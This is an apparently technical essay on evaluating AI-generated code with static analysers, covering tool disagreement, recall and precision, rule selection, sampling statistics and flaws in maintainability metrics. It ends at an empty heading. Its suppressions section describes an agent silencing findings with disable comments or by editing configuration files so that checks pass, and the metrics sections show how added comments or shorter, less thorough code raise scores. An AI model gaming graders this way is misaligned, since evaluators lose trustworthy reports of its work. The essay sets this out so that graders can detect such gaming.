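Security analysers can flag very different shares of the same programs. According to Kadam, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. These figures come from the text of the study by Alrashedy and colleagues, but the ranges in its results table are wider, at 28.6% to 48.5% for Bandit and 9.1% to 32.2% for CodeQL. Bandit flagged 1.4 to 4.2 times as many programs as CodeQL in all nine combinations of the study's three models and three sets of prompts.

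The tools also disagreed about which model was safest. These are the shares of programs they flagged on LLMSecEval, a set of 150 prompts about common security weaknesses:

| Model | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 18.1% |
| CodeLlama | 28.6% | 20.7% |

GPT-4 ranks last by Bandit's count and first by CodeQL's. The models are old, but because the disagreement is between the analysers, it would affect comparisons of newer models too.

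The difference is probably partly due to how each tool works. Bandit flags `count_rows` because of the shape of one expression. CodeQL would normally flag it only if it found a path from untrusted data to the query, and a lone function contains no web form or other source of such data. The tools also cover different weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* set out to check for 25 dangerous kinds of weakness and found that CodeQL's queries covered only some of them. Neither percentage is a rate of real vulnerabilities, because Alrashedy and colleagues relied on the analysers' reports to identify vulnerabilities and acknowledge that their evaluation may miss some.

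### What the tools miss

To measure how many defects an analyser misses, researchers run it on code with known defects. Recall is the share of those defects it detects, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Li and colleagues collected 120 real Java vulnerabilities and checked them by hand. Each came from a different project, and the projects averaged 300,000 lines of code. CodeQL detected 27 of the vulnerabilities, a recall of 22.5%, and about 90% of its reports were false alarms.

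One of the vulnerabilities CodeQL missed was in cron-utils, a Java library that handles schedules for repeated jobs. When a user enters an invalid schedule, cron-utils copies the text into an error message, and another Java library then runs any commands embedded in that message. CodeQL can follow data across a large program, but its list of sinks did not include the method that runs the commands. People write these lists by hand, and CodeQL's lists cover more than 360 modules of popular Java libraries. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the missing entries and filter the resulting reports, which raised the number of detected vulnerabilities to 55.

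More recent results for CodeQL are no better. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), CodeQL gave 199 warnings about path traversal, the flaw in the file-reading example above, and 16 were correct. Its precision was 8.04%, and its recall was 32.65% on 49 known cases. Both figures appear to count only matches with those cases, so a warning about a real but unlisted flaw would count as false, and the true precision could be higher.

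In the same study, CodeQL found 10% of resource leaks (such as unclosed files), SpotBugs found 6%, and a detector that used GPT-5.4 found 66%. A grader looking for a particular kind of defect may do better with a language model than with a general-purpose analyser, as long as the model's reports get the same checks.

Recall is also low for bugs unrelated to security. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) ran six tools on several collections of real bugs. PMD and SonarQube, the best two, detected only about 10% of the bugs. Error Prone, a bug finder from Google, detected 7.5%, and SpotBugs 6%. Detection rates varied widely between collections, with SonarQube finding 19.4% of the bugs in one and 4.2% in another.

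Of 30 bugs that the researchers examined, 19 could be recognized only with knowledge of the program's subject. In one, a mathematics library computed the rank of a matrix incorrectly under certain conditions. Nobody could write a general rule to detect that error, but a unit test with the right matrix would catch it.

Even these low figures may be too high. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) found that SpotBugs located about 12% of bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement. The researchers counted a bug as located if SpotBugs reported any problem on that line, even an unrelated one. They also turned on all its low-confidence warnings, which produced more than 200 million reports.

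Precision is higher for ordinary findings than for CodeQL's security findings. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) cites a comparison of six tools in which PMD had 52% precision and FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs, had 57%. Nearly half the findings from such tools could still be wrong or irrelevant.

Kadam notes that some studies count a finding only if several tools agree. This removes many false alarms but also many real defects. If two tools each detected 20% of defects independently, they would agree on only 4%, while at least one would detect 36%. Real tools overlap more than that, but requiring agreement still suits a grader who needs few false alarms, while counting every tool's findings suits one who has people to check them.

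Since recall is this low, a clean report is weak evidence that a program has no bugs. A comparison between models can still be informative if every program goes through the same analyser with the same settings and the analyser is equally likely to catch each model's mistakes. The GPT-4 example shows that the second condition can fail.

### Fixing versions and choosing rules

A new release of an analyser can change a model's score even when the code is the same. Pylint 3.3 added a separate rule for too many positional arguments, so it reports two findings for the six-argument `book` function, while earlier versions report only one. The grader should pin the analyser version and the exact list of rules, and rerun the analysis on older code whenever either changes.

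*Just another copy and paste?* (2024) compares ChatGPT's Java code with Stack Overflow answers. It documents its CodeQL setup well, giving the version (2.16.1), the query suite (java-security-and-quality) and the number of queries (234). Huang and colleagues used Pylint 3.3.5 and Dong used 3.3.7, but this small difference matters far less to a comparison of their results than the rules they kept.

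Style findings should be counted separately from suspected bugs, which they can easily outnumber. According to figures from Huang and colleagues, 82% of Pylint's findings in the code that OpenAI's o3 wrote for hard tasks were about conventions. A combined total can also make comparisons misleading. In Dong's comparison, the models' solutions averaged 1.77 findings and the human reference solutions 4.27, but the human findings were mostly about style, while the models more often made errors such as using a variable that did not exist.

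The tool's own categories are not enough to make this separation. On hard tasks, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 61.92 Pylint findings per program and EXAONE-4.0-32B averaged 15.09. Nearly all of the difference comes from the warning category, which Huang and colleagues count towards reliability. Without warnings, the averages are 14.87 and 14.86.

The first model's programs averaged 47.05 warnings in 49.66 lines of code, or almost one per line. That suggests a rule that can fire on every line, such as Pylint's W0311 for unusual indentation, rather than 47 separate suspected bugs. Pylint classifies W0311 as a warning, although consistent two-space indentation is harmless. Before comparing totals, a grader should list the ten or so most frequent rules and decide which category each belongs in.

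Some rules don't suit a given task. Dong told the models to leave out comments and descriptions because these made answers too long, then dropped the rules that require them. Dong also dropped rules about whitespace and naming, failures of Pylint itself, and findings about imports, reasoning that Pylint cannot judge imports without the rest of the project.

That last reason does not cover every import rule, since an unused import is visible in a single file. A better reason to drop the unused-import rule for BigCodeBench-Hard, one of Dong's two benchmarks, is that the prompts supply the import lines, so an unused import may not be the model's fault.

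Dong kept the rule for undefined variables, which was among the most often violated. Some violations were real errors, as when a model defined `PEOPLE_COUNT` and then wrote `PEOPEN_COUNT`. Others arose because the second benchmark, CoderEval, takes functions from real projects, where a name may be defined elsewhere. The remedy is to put the function back into its project before running the analyser, because applying the rule to isolated functions penalises correct code and dropping it would hide the real errors.

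The grader should finalize the rule list before seeing the models' scores, and publish it with the reason for each exclusion. Otherwise, the grader can easily drop rules that make a favoured model look bad.

### Counting suppressions

Developers can tell an analyser to ignore a finding by adding a comment to the code. In the `read_numbers` function, a model could leave the overly broad exception handler as it was and silence Pylint:

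```python
except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
    pass
```

A suppression comment hides a finding without fixing the fault. Most tools support one, such as `# noqa` for Ruff, `# type: ignore` for mypy, `# nosec` for Bandit, `NOSONAR` for SonarQube and `NOLINT` for Clang-Tidy. Declaring a value's type as `Any` has much the same effect in mypy, because it turns off most checks on that value.

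Some suppressions are reasonable because they silence false alarms, so a grader should count suppressions separately and read a sample, without treating each one as a defect. Where the tool allows it, the simplest method is to run the analysis with suppressions switched off, using `--ignore-noqa` in Ruff or `--ignore-nosec` in Bandit. Pylint can list the findings that comments have silenced.

*Quieting the Static* notes that users can configure FindBugs through command-line options, configuration files and annotations in the source code. An agent that can edit a whole project could use a configuration file to switch off a rule for every file at once, suppressing far more warnings than a comment can. The grader should keep the configuration somewhere the agent cannot change it, and check for edits to the project's own copy.

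### Estimating precision from a sample

Published precision figures come from other code, often written by people, so a grader needs to estimate precision on the programs being graded. The grader can draw findings at random and have someone check each one, ideally without knowing which model wrote the code. For a suspected bug, the checker should try to find an input that makes the program misbehave. For a smell, the checker can confirm that the code breaks the rule, but that doesn't show whether developers would agree that it matters.

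Precision varies a great deal between rules, so it is better to sample each common rule separately. Suppose two models' Java programs produce 1,000 findings in total, 800 for possible null dereferences and 200 for unclosed files. A reviewer checks 50 of each and judges 20 of the null findings and 45 of the file findings to be real. The precision is 40% for the first rule and 90% for the second. Overall precision weights each by its share of the findings:

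$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.50$$

Pooling the 100 checked findings would give 65%, which is too high because the sample contains far more of the file findings than their share of the total. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 \times \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{50} + 0.2^2 \times \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{50}} \approx 0.056$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%. The next table applies the two rules' precisions to each model's findings.

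| | Possible null dereferences | Unclosed files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, model X | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Findings, model Y | 300 | 160 | 460 |
| Estimated real defects, model X | 200 | 36 | 236 |
| Estimated real defects, model Y | 120 | 144 | 264 |

Model X has 80 more findings than model Y but an estimated 28 fewer real defects. The margin of error on that difference is about 29, so the sample is slightly too small to show that model Y is worse, though it does show that the raw count is no basis for preferring model Y. The calculation assumes that each rule is equally precise on both models' code, which the reviewer can test by sampling each model's findings separately.

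Checking an analyser's findings cannot reveal the defects it missed, but unit tests can help find them. If the tests are sound, every program that fails them contains at least one real defect. The reviewer can take a sample of failing programs, work out why each one fails, and see whether any finding identifies the cause. A finding elsewhere in the program, or an unrelated one on the same line, should not count. The share of sampled programs whose cause is identified gives a rough estimate of the analyser's recall for the mistakes these models make on these tasks, though it leaves out any defects that the tests also miss.

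## Computing complexity and maintainability scores

A reviewer can check a static analysis finding by reading the line it points to, but can't check a maintainability score of 54 that way, because the score is correct whenever the arithmetic is. A grader can instead find out what goes into each score and how much it changes when the code changes. Most of these scores depend heavily on the amount of code.

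### Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points in the code plus one. Radon, a tool that computes such scores for Python, counts each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `with`, `assert`, comprehension, and `and` or `or` as one decision point, according to its *Introduction to Code Metrics*. An `else` adds nothing, because the decision is at the `if`. Radon also converts the score into a letter grade, from A (1 to 5) to F (41 or more).

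The original `read_numbers` function contains one `for`, two `if` statements and one `except`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5. The repaired version is much easier to follow, but it has only one fewer `if`, so its score drops only to 4.

Cognitive complexity separates the two versions better because it takes nesting into account. It adds one for each break in the straight-line flow, such as an `if`, a loop or an exception handler, plus one for every level of nesting around it. In the original function, the `for` adds 1, the first `if` 2, the second `if` 3 and the `except` 4, for a total of 10. The repaired version scores 4, with 1 for the `if`, 1 for the `for` and 2 for the `except` inside the loop. An un-nested `switch` statement with ten cases adds about ten to cyclomatic complexity but only one to cognitive complexity. Neither count by itself can establish what programmers find hard,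 because that requires experiments with people.

Complexity scores in different languages are not equivalent because tools count decisions differently in each language. According to SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, SonarQube adds one to the score for each lambda expression in C++ and for each `??` (a fallback for missing values) in C#.

File totals cause a different problem. SonarQube adds up the scores of a file's functions, and every function starts at 1. If a model splits a function with a complexity of 10 into five shorter ones without changing any decisions, the file's total rises to 14.

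Averages can also mislead, because they can hide a few very complex functions. In *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) report from their work as consultants assessing companies' software that most functions are very simple, a few are extremely complex, and problems tend to be in those few. If nine functions have a complexity of 1 and a tenth has 41, the average is 5, which would earn an A from Radon even though the tenth function would get an F. A grader should report the highest score, or the share of functions above a threshold, next to any average.

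### Halstead volume

Halstead volume measures size by counting symbols instead of lines. It divides the code into operators, such as `+` and `=`, and operands, such as variable names and numbers. If N is the total number of symbols and η the number of different ones, the volume is

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

The line `total = price * count + price` has three operators, all different, and four operands, three of them different. That makes N = 7 and η = 6, so V = 7 × log₂ 6, or about 18.1.

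Heitlager and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as an operator in modern languages. For example, `max(a, b)` has a Halstead volume of 15.5 if the brackets and comma count as operators, but 4.8 if `max` is the only operator and `a` and `b` are the only operands. Volumes from different tools are therefore not comparable, and neither are scores that include them.

### The maintainability index

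The maintainability index combines the Halstead volume V, the cyclomatic complexity G and the number of source lines L:

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2 \ln L$$

Higher is meant to be better. Microsoft's Visual Studio multiplies the result by 100/171, so that the scale runs up to 100, and replaces negative scores with 0. For a function with a volume of 250, a complexity of 6 and 20 lines, the calculation is

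$$171 - 5.2 \ln 250 - 0.23 \times 6 - 16.2 \ln 20 \approx 171 - 28.7 - 1.4 - 48.5 = 92.4$$

On the 0–100 scale, that is 54. The next table shows what happens to this score when parts of the function double.

| Change | Points lost on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Complexity from 6 to 12 | 0.8 |
| Volume from 250 to 500 | 2.1 |
| Length from 20 to 40 lines | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.5 |

Doubling the number of paths through the function lowers its maintainability index by less than one point. Doubling the function's length lowers the index as much as adding about 49 decision points would. The index mostly measures size, and it counts size twice because volume also grows with length.

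Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, going from 5 lines to 10 lowers the maintainability score as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Small differences in length therefore matter a lot in short generated functions. Adding a sixth line to a five-line function lowers the score by 1.7 points, about as much as adding 13 decision points.

The score also depends on whether the grader applies the formula to each function or to the whole file. Two functions like the one above would each score 54, but a file containing both would score about 44.5. Comparing whole-file scores for a model that writes one long file and a model that writes several short ones would mostly measure how the models divide their code.

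### How Oman and Hagemeister fitted the index

The constants in the formula come from a small study of software from the 1980s. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, recounts that Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced the index in 1992. They studied several Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, each 1,000 to 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister then computed 40 metrics for the systems and used regression to find a combination that matched the ratings.

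The lecture slides *Maintainability Index* by yegor256 quote an early account of the index's development that mentions about 50 regression models. The model that seemed most widely applicable used Halstead's effort, which is volume multiplied by a difficulty score. Later versions use volume instead.

With so many metrics and models and so few systems, some formula was likely to fit well by chance. Van Deursen notes that the experiments reported no statistical significance. The engineers rated whole systems, so the study doesn't show that the formula can rank single 20-line functions, which people now use it to do with generated code.

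The Software Engineering Institute, which promoted the maintainability index in 1997, advised users to test its coefficients on each major system. According to van Deursen, tool vendors copied the coefficients without recalibrating them. Coleman, Ash and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Using metrics to evaluate software system maintainability* that complexity metrics rarely measure a system's inherent complexity but are very good at comparing one part of it with another. Using such metrics to rank models on unrelated tasks goes well beyond comparing parts of one system.

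Heitlager and colleagues used the Maintainability Index with clients for four years and found that a low score did not show developers what to fix. They also could not explain to developers why the formula multiplies complexity by 0.23, except that this number fit the original ratings.

The thresholds are just as hard to justify. Visual Studio treats a score of 20 or more as high maintainability, and van Deursen could not find out why. The 1994 article used thresholds of 85 and 65 on the original scale, or about 50 and 38 out of 100, so code that scores 25 falls in the article's lowest class but in Visual Studio's highest. Part of the difference may come from comments, which the older formula includes and Visual Studio's omits.

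Suppose the 20-line function grows ninefold, to 180 lines, a volume of 2,250 and a complexity of 54. Its maintainability score is still just over 20. Visual Studio would rate it highly maintainable, while Radon would grade its complexity F.

### Radon's comment term

Radon adds a term for comments, which can change the score more than anything else in a short program:

$$\text{MI}_{\text{Radon}} = \max\left[0,\ \frac{100}{171}\left(\text{MI} + 50 \sin\sqrt{2.4\,C}\right)\right]$$

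MI is the original index before rescaling, and C is the percentage of comment lines multiplied by π/180, as if it were an angle in degrees. A sine is at most 1, so the sine term can add at most 50 × 100/171, or about 29 points.

| Comment lines | Points added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 59% | 29 |
| 100% | 26 |

The first few comments raise the score the most, and the comment term starts to fall once comments exceed 59% of lines. The function that scored 54 would score about 67 if 5% of its lines, or one in every 20, were comments. Halving its length would add only half as many points.

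Versions of this term differ slightly. Heitlager and colleagues give 2.46, while Radon's documentation gives 2.4. Another metrics tool, kimun, also uses 2.46, and its source code describes this as matching Radon's program. The choice changes the score by less than half a point.

Radon counts multi-line strings as comments by default. In Python these are usually the descriptions at the top of functions, and benchmarks such as HumanEval supply that description in the prompt. If the grader analyses the prompt together with the model's answer, every program gets a maintainability bonus for text the model didn't write. If it analyses only the answer, a model gets the bonus for repeating the description.

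Results that Huang and colleagues obtained with Radon show how large the effect can be. These are averages over the hard tasks that each model solved correctly:

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 42.1 | 38.7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| Comment lines | 0.03 | 17.3 |
| Maintainability index | 40.7 | 66.7 |

Gemini's programs score 26 points higher than DeepSeek's. By the formula, their shorter length and lower complexity account for about one point, and even if DeepSeek's programs had twice the volume of Gemini's, that would explain only two more. Gemini's 17.3 comment lines are worth about 29 points if counted as a share of source lines (45%), or 24 if counted as a share of all lines (23%). The comments therefore explain nearly the whole gap. Two other models that wrote almost no comments, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and EXAONE-4.0-32B, also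 scored close to 40.

The comment term cannot explain every difference between models. Claude Opus 4 wrote 6.4 comment lines per program but scored 76.0, higher than Gemini. Its programs were shorter, at 27 source lines, but this accounts for only part of its lead. Each model solved a different set of hard tasks, and the distribution of comments across programs also matters. The term rises steeply at first, so a few comments in every program raise the average more than many comments in some programs and none in others.

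The comment term also doesn't reflect whether the comments are useful. It gives the same points for a line of commented-out code as for a clear explanation, and Heitlager and colleagues say that comments are most often commented-out code. They found no relation between the number of comment lines and maintainability, and suggest that developers may write more comments where the code is harder to understand. A grader who uses Radon's index should strip the comments first and report them separately. Radon's documentation calls the index "a very experimental metric" and advises taking it less seriously than the tool's other scores.

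### SonarQube's technical-debt ratio

SonarQube derives its maintainability grade from findings. Each rule comes with an estimate of the minutes needed to fix one violation, and the sum over all maintainability findings is the technical debt. SonarQube then divides the debt by an estimate of what the code cost to write:

$$\text{debt ratio} = \frac{\text{minutes to fix all maintainability findings}}{30 \times \text{lines of code}}$$

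SonarSource's example project has 63,987 lines and 122,563 minutes of debt, which gives a ratio of 6.4% and a grade of B. A ratio of up to 5% earns an A, below 10% a B, below 20% a C, below 50% a D, and anything higher an E.

The default of 30 minutes per line has no clear origin. According to a reply on Sonar's user forum, in the thread *Where does the 0.06 days development cost come from*, the figure's source is "a little bit lost in the mists of time", and the figure should also cover work such as testing. SonarSource's *Code metrics* explains how to change both this figure and the boundaries between grades. At 10 minutes per line, the example project's ratio would be 19.2% and its grade a C, with no change to its code.

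With the default settings, an A is easy to get. A 20-line function has a notional development time of ten hours, so six five-minute problems bring its debt ratio to only 5%, which is still an A. In the Java study by Sabra and colleagues, the model with the highest finding density had 32.45 findings per 1,000 lines. Even if all of them counted towards maintainability, they would have to take more than 46 minutes each to fix, on average, to bring the grade below an A. All five models in that study would therefore get an A unless their findings took unusually long to fix. The ratio or the debt in minutes would be more informative.

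Longer code can improve this grade while lowering the maintainability index. Suppose a 20-line function has 36 minutes of debt, which gives it a ratio of 6% and a B. If the model adds ten unnecessary lines that break no rule, the ratio falls to 4% and the grade rises to an A, but the extra length alone lowers the maintainability index by nearly four points. When the two scores conflict, a grader should check the code's length first.

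SonarQube's reliability and security grades, unlike its maintainability grade, depend on the most severe issue found and ignore the program's length. A single issue at the highest severity gives an E. Longer programs have more chances to contain one, so writing more code can improve a model's maintainability grade and worsen its reliability grade.

### Human and generated functions compared

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) computes these scores for 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects and for AI-generated counterparts to each. DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C) generated the counterparts from only the function's first line and its description. The table gives averages, with the three models combined.

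| Language | Written by | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 12.8 | 4.0 | 611 | 60.6 |
| Python | Models | 6.6 | 2.5 | 274 | 68.5 |
| Java | People | 14.1 | 3.7 | 602 | 59.8 |
| Java | Models | 7.8 | 2.2 | 297 | 66.7 |
| C | People | 26.4 | 6.0 | 1,030 | 52.1 |
| C | Models | 11.4 | 3.3 | 400 | 62.2 |

The generated functions were about half as long as the human ones and had a little over half as much branching. Their maintainability index was 7 to 10 points higher in every language. Improta and colleagues warn against reading this as better quality, because the formula automatically gives shorter code a higher score.

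The Python averages support the warning. When they are put into the formula, the difference in length adds 6.3 points to the models' score, the difference in volume 2.4 and the difference in branching 0.2. The total of 8.9 points exceeds the models' actual advantage of 7.9, so size alone is enough to explain it.

### Why leaving things out raises the score

Both of the functions below read a port number from a file, but only the second allows for things going wrong:

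```python
def read_port(path):
    return int(open(path).read())
```

```python
def read_port(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            port = int(f.read())
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return 8080
    if not 0 < port < 65536:
        raise ValueError("port out of range")
    return port
```

The first version crashes if the file is missing and accepts 99999, which is not a valid port. The second handles both cases, but it has nine lines instead of two and a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 1. The extra length alone lowers its maintainability index by about 14 points, and its higher volume and complexity lower it further. Both versions would pass a unit test that uses a valid file.

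Improta and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between people and models. They suggest that the human functions are longer because they handle errors and edge cases and check their inputs. Some of the findings are consistent with this. In C, Clang-Tidy reported 87,606 unused parameters in DeepSeek-Coder's functions and 17,435 in the human ones, and a function that ignores one of its inputs may well be incomplete. DeepSeek-Coder also wrote the shortest C functions, at 7.1 lines on average, and the analyser found 17,010 places where they failed to check whether a call had succeeded.

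This evidence is indirect, because nobody ran tests on the functions. A description often leaves out things the original developer knew about the project, so a model may have omitted a check because the description didn't indicate that the project needed one. The omission would still shorten the code and raise its score, but the fault would lie in the task rather than the model.

In *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*, a review of metrics for research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) also call cyclomatic complexity an indicator of how complex the code's structure is, not a validated measure of maintainability. They warn that generated code can score well and still be hard to understand or extend.

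### Controlling for size

If complexity scores carried information beyond length, they should still be related to analyser findings among functions of equal length. Improta and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which remove the part of a relation that a third quantity can account for. For a score x, the number of findings y and the length z, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

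In the human-written Java code, the maintainability index added almost nothing to a count of lines as a predictor of the number of findings. The index had a Spearman correlation of −0.51 with the number of findings, and length had one of +0.55. Spearman correlations compare the order of the values instead of their size. Controlling for length reduced the index's correlation to −0.01. These three figures imply that the index and length correlate at about −0.92.

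The correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell from about +0.49 to +0.13, slightly less than the drop for Halstead volume, from about +0.49 to +0.05. The pattern was similar for human-written code in Python and C. For security findings, no measure's correlation remained stronger than 0.21 in either direction, for any language or author.

Even the +0.13 correlation may be inflated, because the Java findings include reports from PMD's own rules on cyclomatic and cognitive complexity. These reports made up about 14% of the findings in the human code, and a complexity score is bound to correlate with rules that flag high complexity.

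Among DeepSeek-Coder's Python functions, those with a better maintainability index tended to have more findings about the design of functions and classes, with a correlation of +0.49 after controlling for length. Improta and colleagues attribute this to simple boilerplate, such as class structures that the rest of the code never uses. Such code scores well because it has few branches and a low volume, but it triggers design rules.

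Given these correlations, a grader who already reports length and findings can expect the maintainability index to add little. However, the correlations are with analyser findings, which are an imperfect measure of quality, so they do not show that complexity is harmless to the people who maintain the code.

### CQBench and newer models

The models in this comparison are old, and newer ones may not write such short functions. Improta and colleagues also built a benchmark, CQBench, from 27,346 tasks. On each task, at least two of the older models had at least three findings each and shared a type of defect or vulnerability. CQBench scores new code with static analysis alone and does not test whether it works.

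Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, wrote functions for 200 tasks in each language. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The general-purpose analysers produced 933 findings for Claude's code and 947 for the human code. Claude's code was worse on security, with at least one security finding in 30.2% of its functions, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The short functions of older models are therefore not a fixed feature of generated code, so a grader should measure length again for each new model.

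The 600 tasks are weak evidence of how often Claude's code has problems in general, because the benchmark contains only tasks that gave earlier models trouble. CQBench also does little to prevent very short answers from scoring well. It rejects an output as too simple only if both its length and its volume are below 10% of the human version's. A function with a tenth of the human version's lines would pass this check and gain almost 22 points on the maintainability index from its length alone.

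## Combining findings with test results

A program can get a better complexity score by leaving out part of the task, so a grader should read each program's static analysis results together with its test result. How the grader combines them matters, because a model's rank can change at every step.

### Scoring a set of standalone programs

This procedure is for benchmarks where each answer is a complete program or function. Edits to an existing project also need a comparison with the code before the edit.

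1. Run the tests on every program and record whether it passes all of them. A program that does not parse fails, and its static analysis results count as missing rather than zero.
2. Run the same analysers, with the same versions and rules, on every program. Compute each score twice, once for all programs and once for the correct-only subset.
3. Report findings per program and findings per 100 lines of source code.
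4. To compare two models' correct programs, use only the tasks that both models solved.
5. Attach a bootstrap interval to the difference between the two models.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the difference between the two models would vary with another sample of similar tasks. With 100 tasks, the grader draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each draw should keep both models' programs for a task together, because a hard task tends to add findings to both. Drawing individual findings instead would make the interval far too narrow, since a program with unusual indentation can have a finding on every line.

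Errors in the tests put programs in the wrong subset, passing or failing. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. One of the researchers, who had written none of the tasks, audited it. For the 135 tasks with an earlier version, the team regraded 1,890 stored programs with the corrected tests. The result changed for 170 programs: 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate barely moved, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

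### 65,663 programs from 73 models

Huang and colleagues applied the first three steps to 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. The programs come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of up to 1,055 contest-style problems, each labelled Easy, Medium or Hard. Its public archive holds ten answers from each model to each problem, and the researchers used the first. They ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on all the programs, then repeated the analysis on those that passed the benchmark's tests.

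The models differed most in their maintainability findings and less in their reliability findings. Style findings made up the largest share of Pylint's reports for most models. SonarQube reported almost no security findings, but contest problems rarely involve files, passwords or databases, so this is not evidence that the models write secure code.

Models that solved more problems generally wrote longer and more complex code. Their code had more style findings but fewer of the definite mistakes that Pylint classes as errors. When Huang and colleagues compared individual programs, those that passed were also longer on average but had fewer SonarQube maintainability findings and a higher maintainability index.

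Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs are short because they are unfinished, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. They give detailed figures for the most accurate model from each of ten organisations. For eight of these models, removing the failures lowers the average length on Hard tasks, so their failed programs were longer on average than their passing ones. Failed programs may be shorter overall partly because strong models write longer code and contribute more of the passing programs.

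Mistral Large is one of the two exceptions, and its rank changes with each step of the analysis. The table compares its Pylint findings on Hard tasks with those of two other models.

| Pylint findings on Hard tasks | o3 | Grok-3 Mini | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per program, all programs | 9.55 | 11.71 | 7.96 |
| Per program, correct-only | 9.71 | 12.49 | 10.23 |
| Per 100 lines, correct-only | 27.04 | 27.23 | 31.67 |

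Mistral Large has the fewest findings of the ten models in the first row, the second fewest in the second row and the third fewest in the third. Its correct programs averaged 32 lines, compared with 26 for all its programs, so its lead in the first row came partly from short programs that did not work.

The Radon scores for the two subsets are harder to compare. On Easy tasks, removing o3's failures hardly changes its average length or number of findings, but lowers its maintainability index from 87.34 to 82.12. Because the index cannot exceed 100, o3 would have to fail at least 29% of the Easy tasks for their removal to lower the average that much. Huang and colleagues therefore probably computed the index differently for the two subsets. A grader can avoid this problem by storing one row of results per program and computing both averages from the same rows.

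### Raw counts and densities

Huang and colleagues calculate finding density by adding up the findings in a group of programs and dividing by the group's total source lines:

$$\text{density} = 100 \times \frac{\text{total findings}}{\text{total source lines}}$$

Dividing total findings by total lines gives long programs more weight than averaging each program's density does. If one program has 1 finding in 5 lines and another has 5 in 95, the first method gives 6 findings per 100 lines and the second gives 12.6. Either method is defensible, but a grader should use the same one throughout.

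The correct programs by Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, show how much the choice between counts and densities matters.

| Correct programs by Qwen3-235B | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines per program | 11.36 | 41.05 |
| Pylint findings per program | 5.19 | 13.87 |
| Pylint findings per 100 lines | 45.68 | 33.78 |
| Style findings per 100 lines | 39.75 | 27.42 |
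| Warnings per 100 lines | 0.77 | 1.88 |
| SonarQube maintainability findings per 100 lines | 5.55 | 5.80 |

The programs for Hard tasks had 2.7 times as many Pylint findings as those for Easy tasks, but they were 3.6 times as long, so their density of findings was about 25% lower. This suggests that the model writes better code when the task is hard, although someone looking only at the raw count could conclude the opposite.

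The fall in density comes entirely from style findings, while the density of warnings more than doubled, so it does not show that the model's code improved either. Some of Pylint's style rules can fire only once per file, such as the rule that requires a description at the top. If every program had 1.9 such findings plus 29 others for every 100 lines, longer programs alone would lower the density from 45.7 to 33.6, with no change in how the model writes each line. Longer programs therefore tend to have lower densities when many findings occur once per file. A grader can count findings from those rules separately, and should avoid comparing densities across tasks of very different lengths.

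### Comparing models on the same tasks

Restricting the analysis to correct programs makes models harder to compare, because each model solves a different set of tasks. The few Hard tasks that a weak model solves are probably the easier ones, where code is shorter and simpler.

Siddeeq and colleagues avoid this by comparing quality only on tasks every model solved. They tested seven models with two prompts each, and all 14 combinations solved the same 120 of the 185 tasks. The weakest combination solved only 139, so the common set could not have exceeded that number. One weak model can therefore shrink the common set and leave mostly easy tasks. With many models, it is better to compare two at a time on the tasks both solved.

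On the 120 common tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues counted style violations with Flake8, a Python style checker. With the standard prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 44.50 violations per 100 logical lines (a count of statements rather than lines of text) and GPT-4o had 16.85. But 98.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's violations concerned whitespace, nearly all of them spaces on otherwise blank lines. Without the whitespace rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.57 violations per 100 logical lines and GPT-4o had 4.64. Comparing the models on the same tasks removes one source of bias, but which model has fewer violations still depends on which rules are counted.

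### The same analysis on HumanEval

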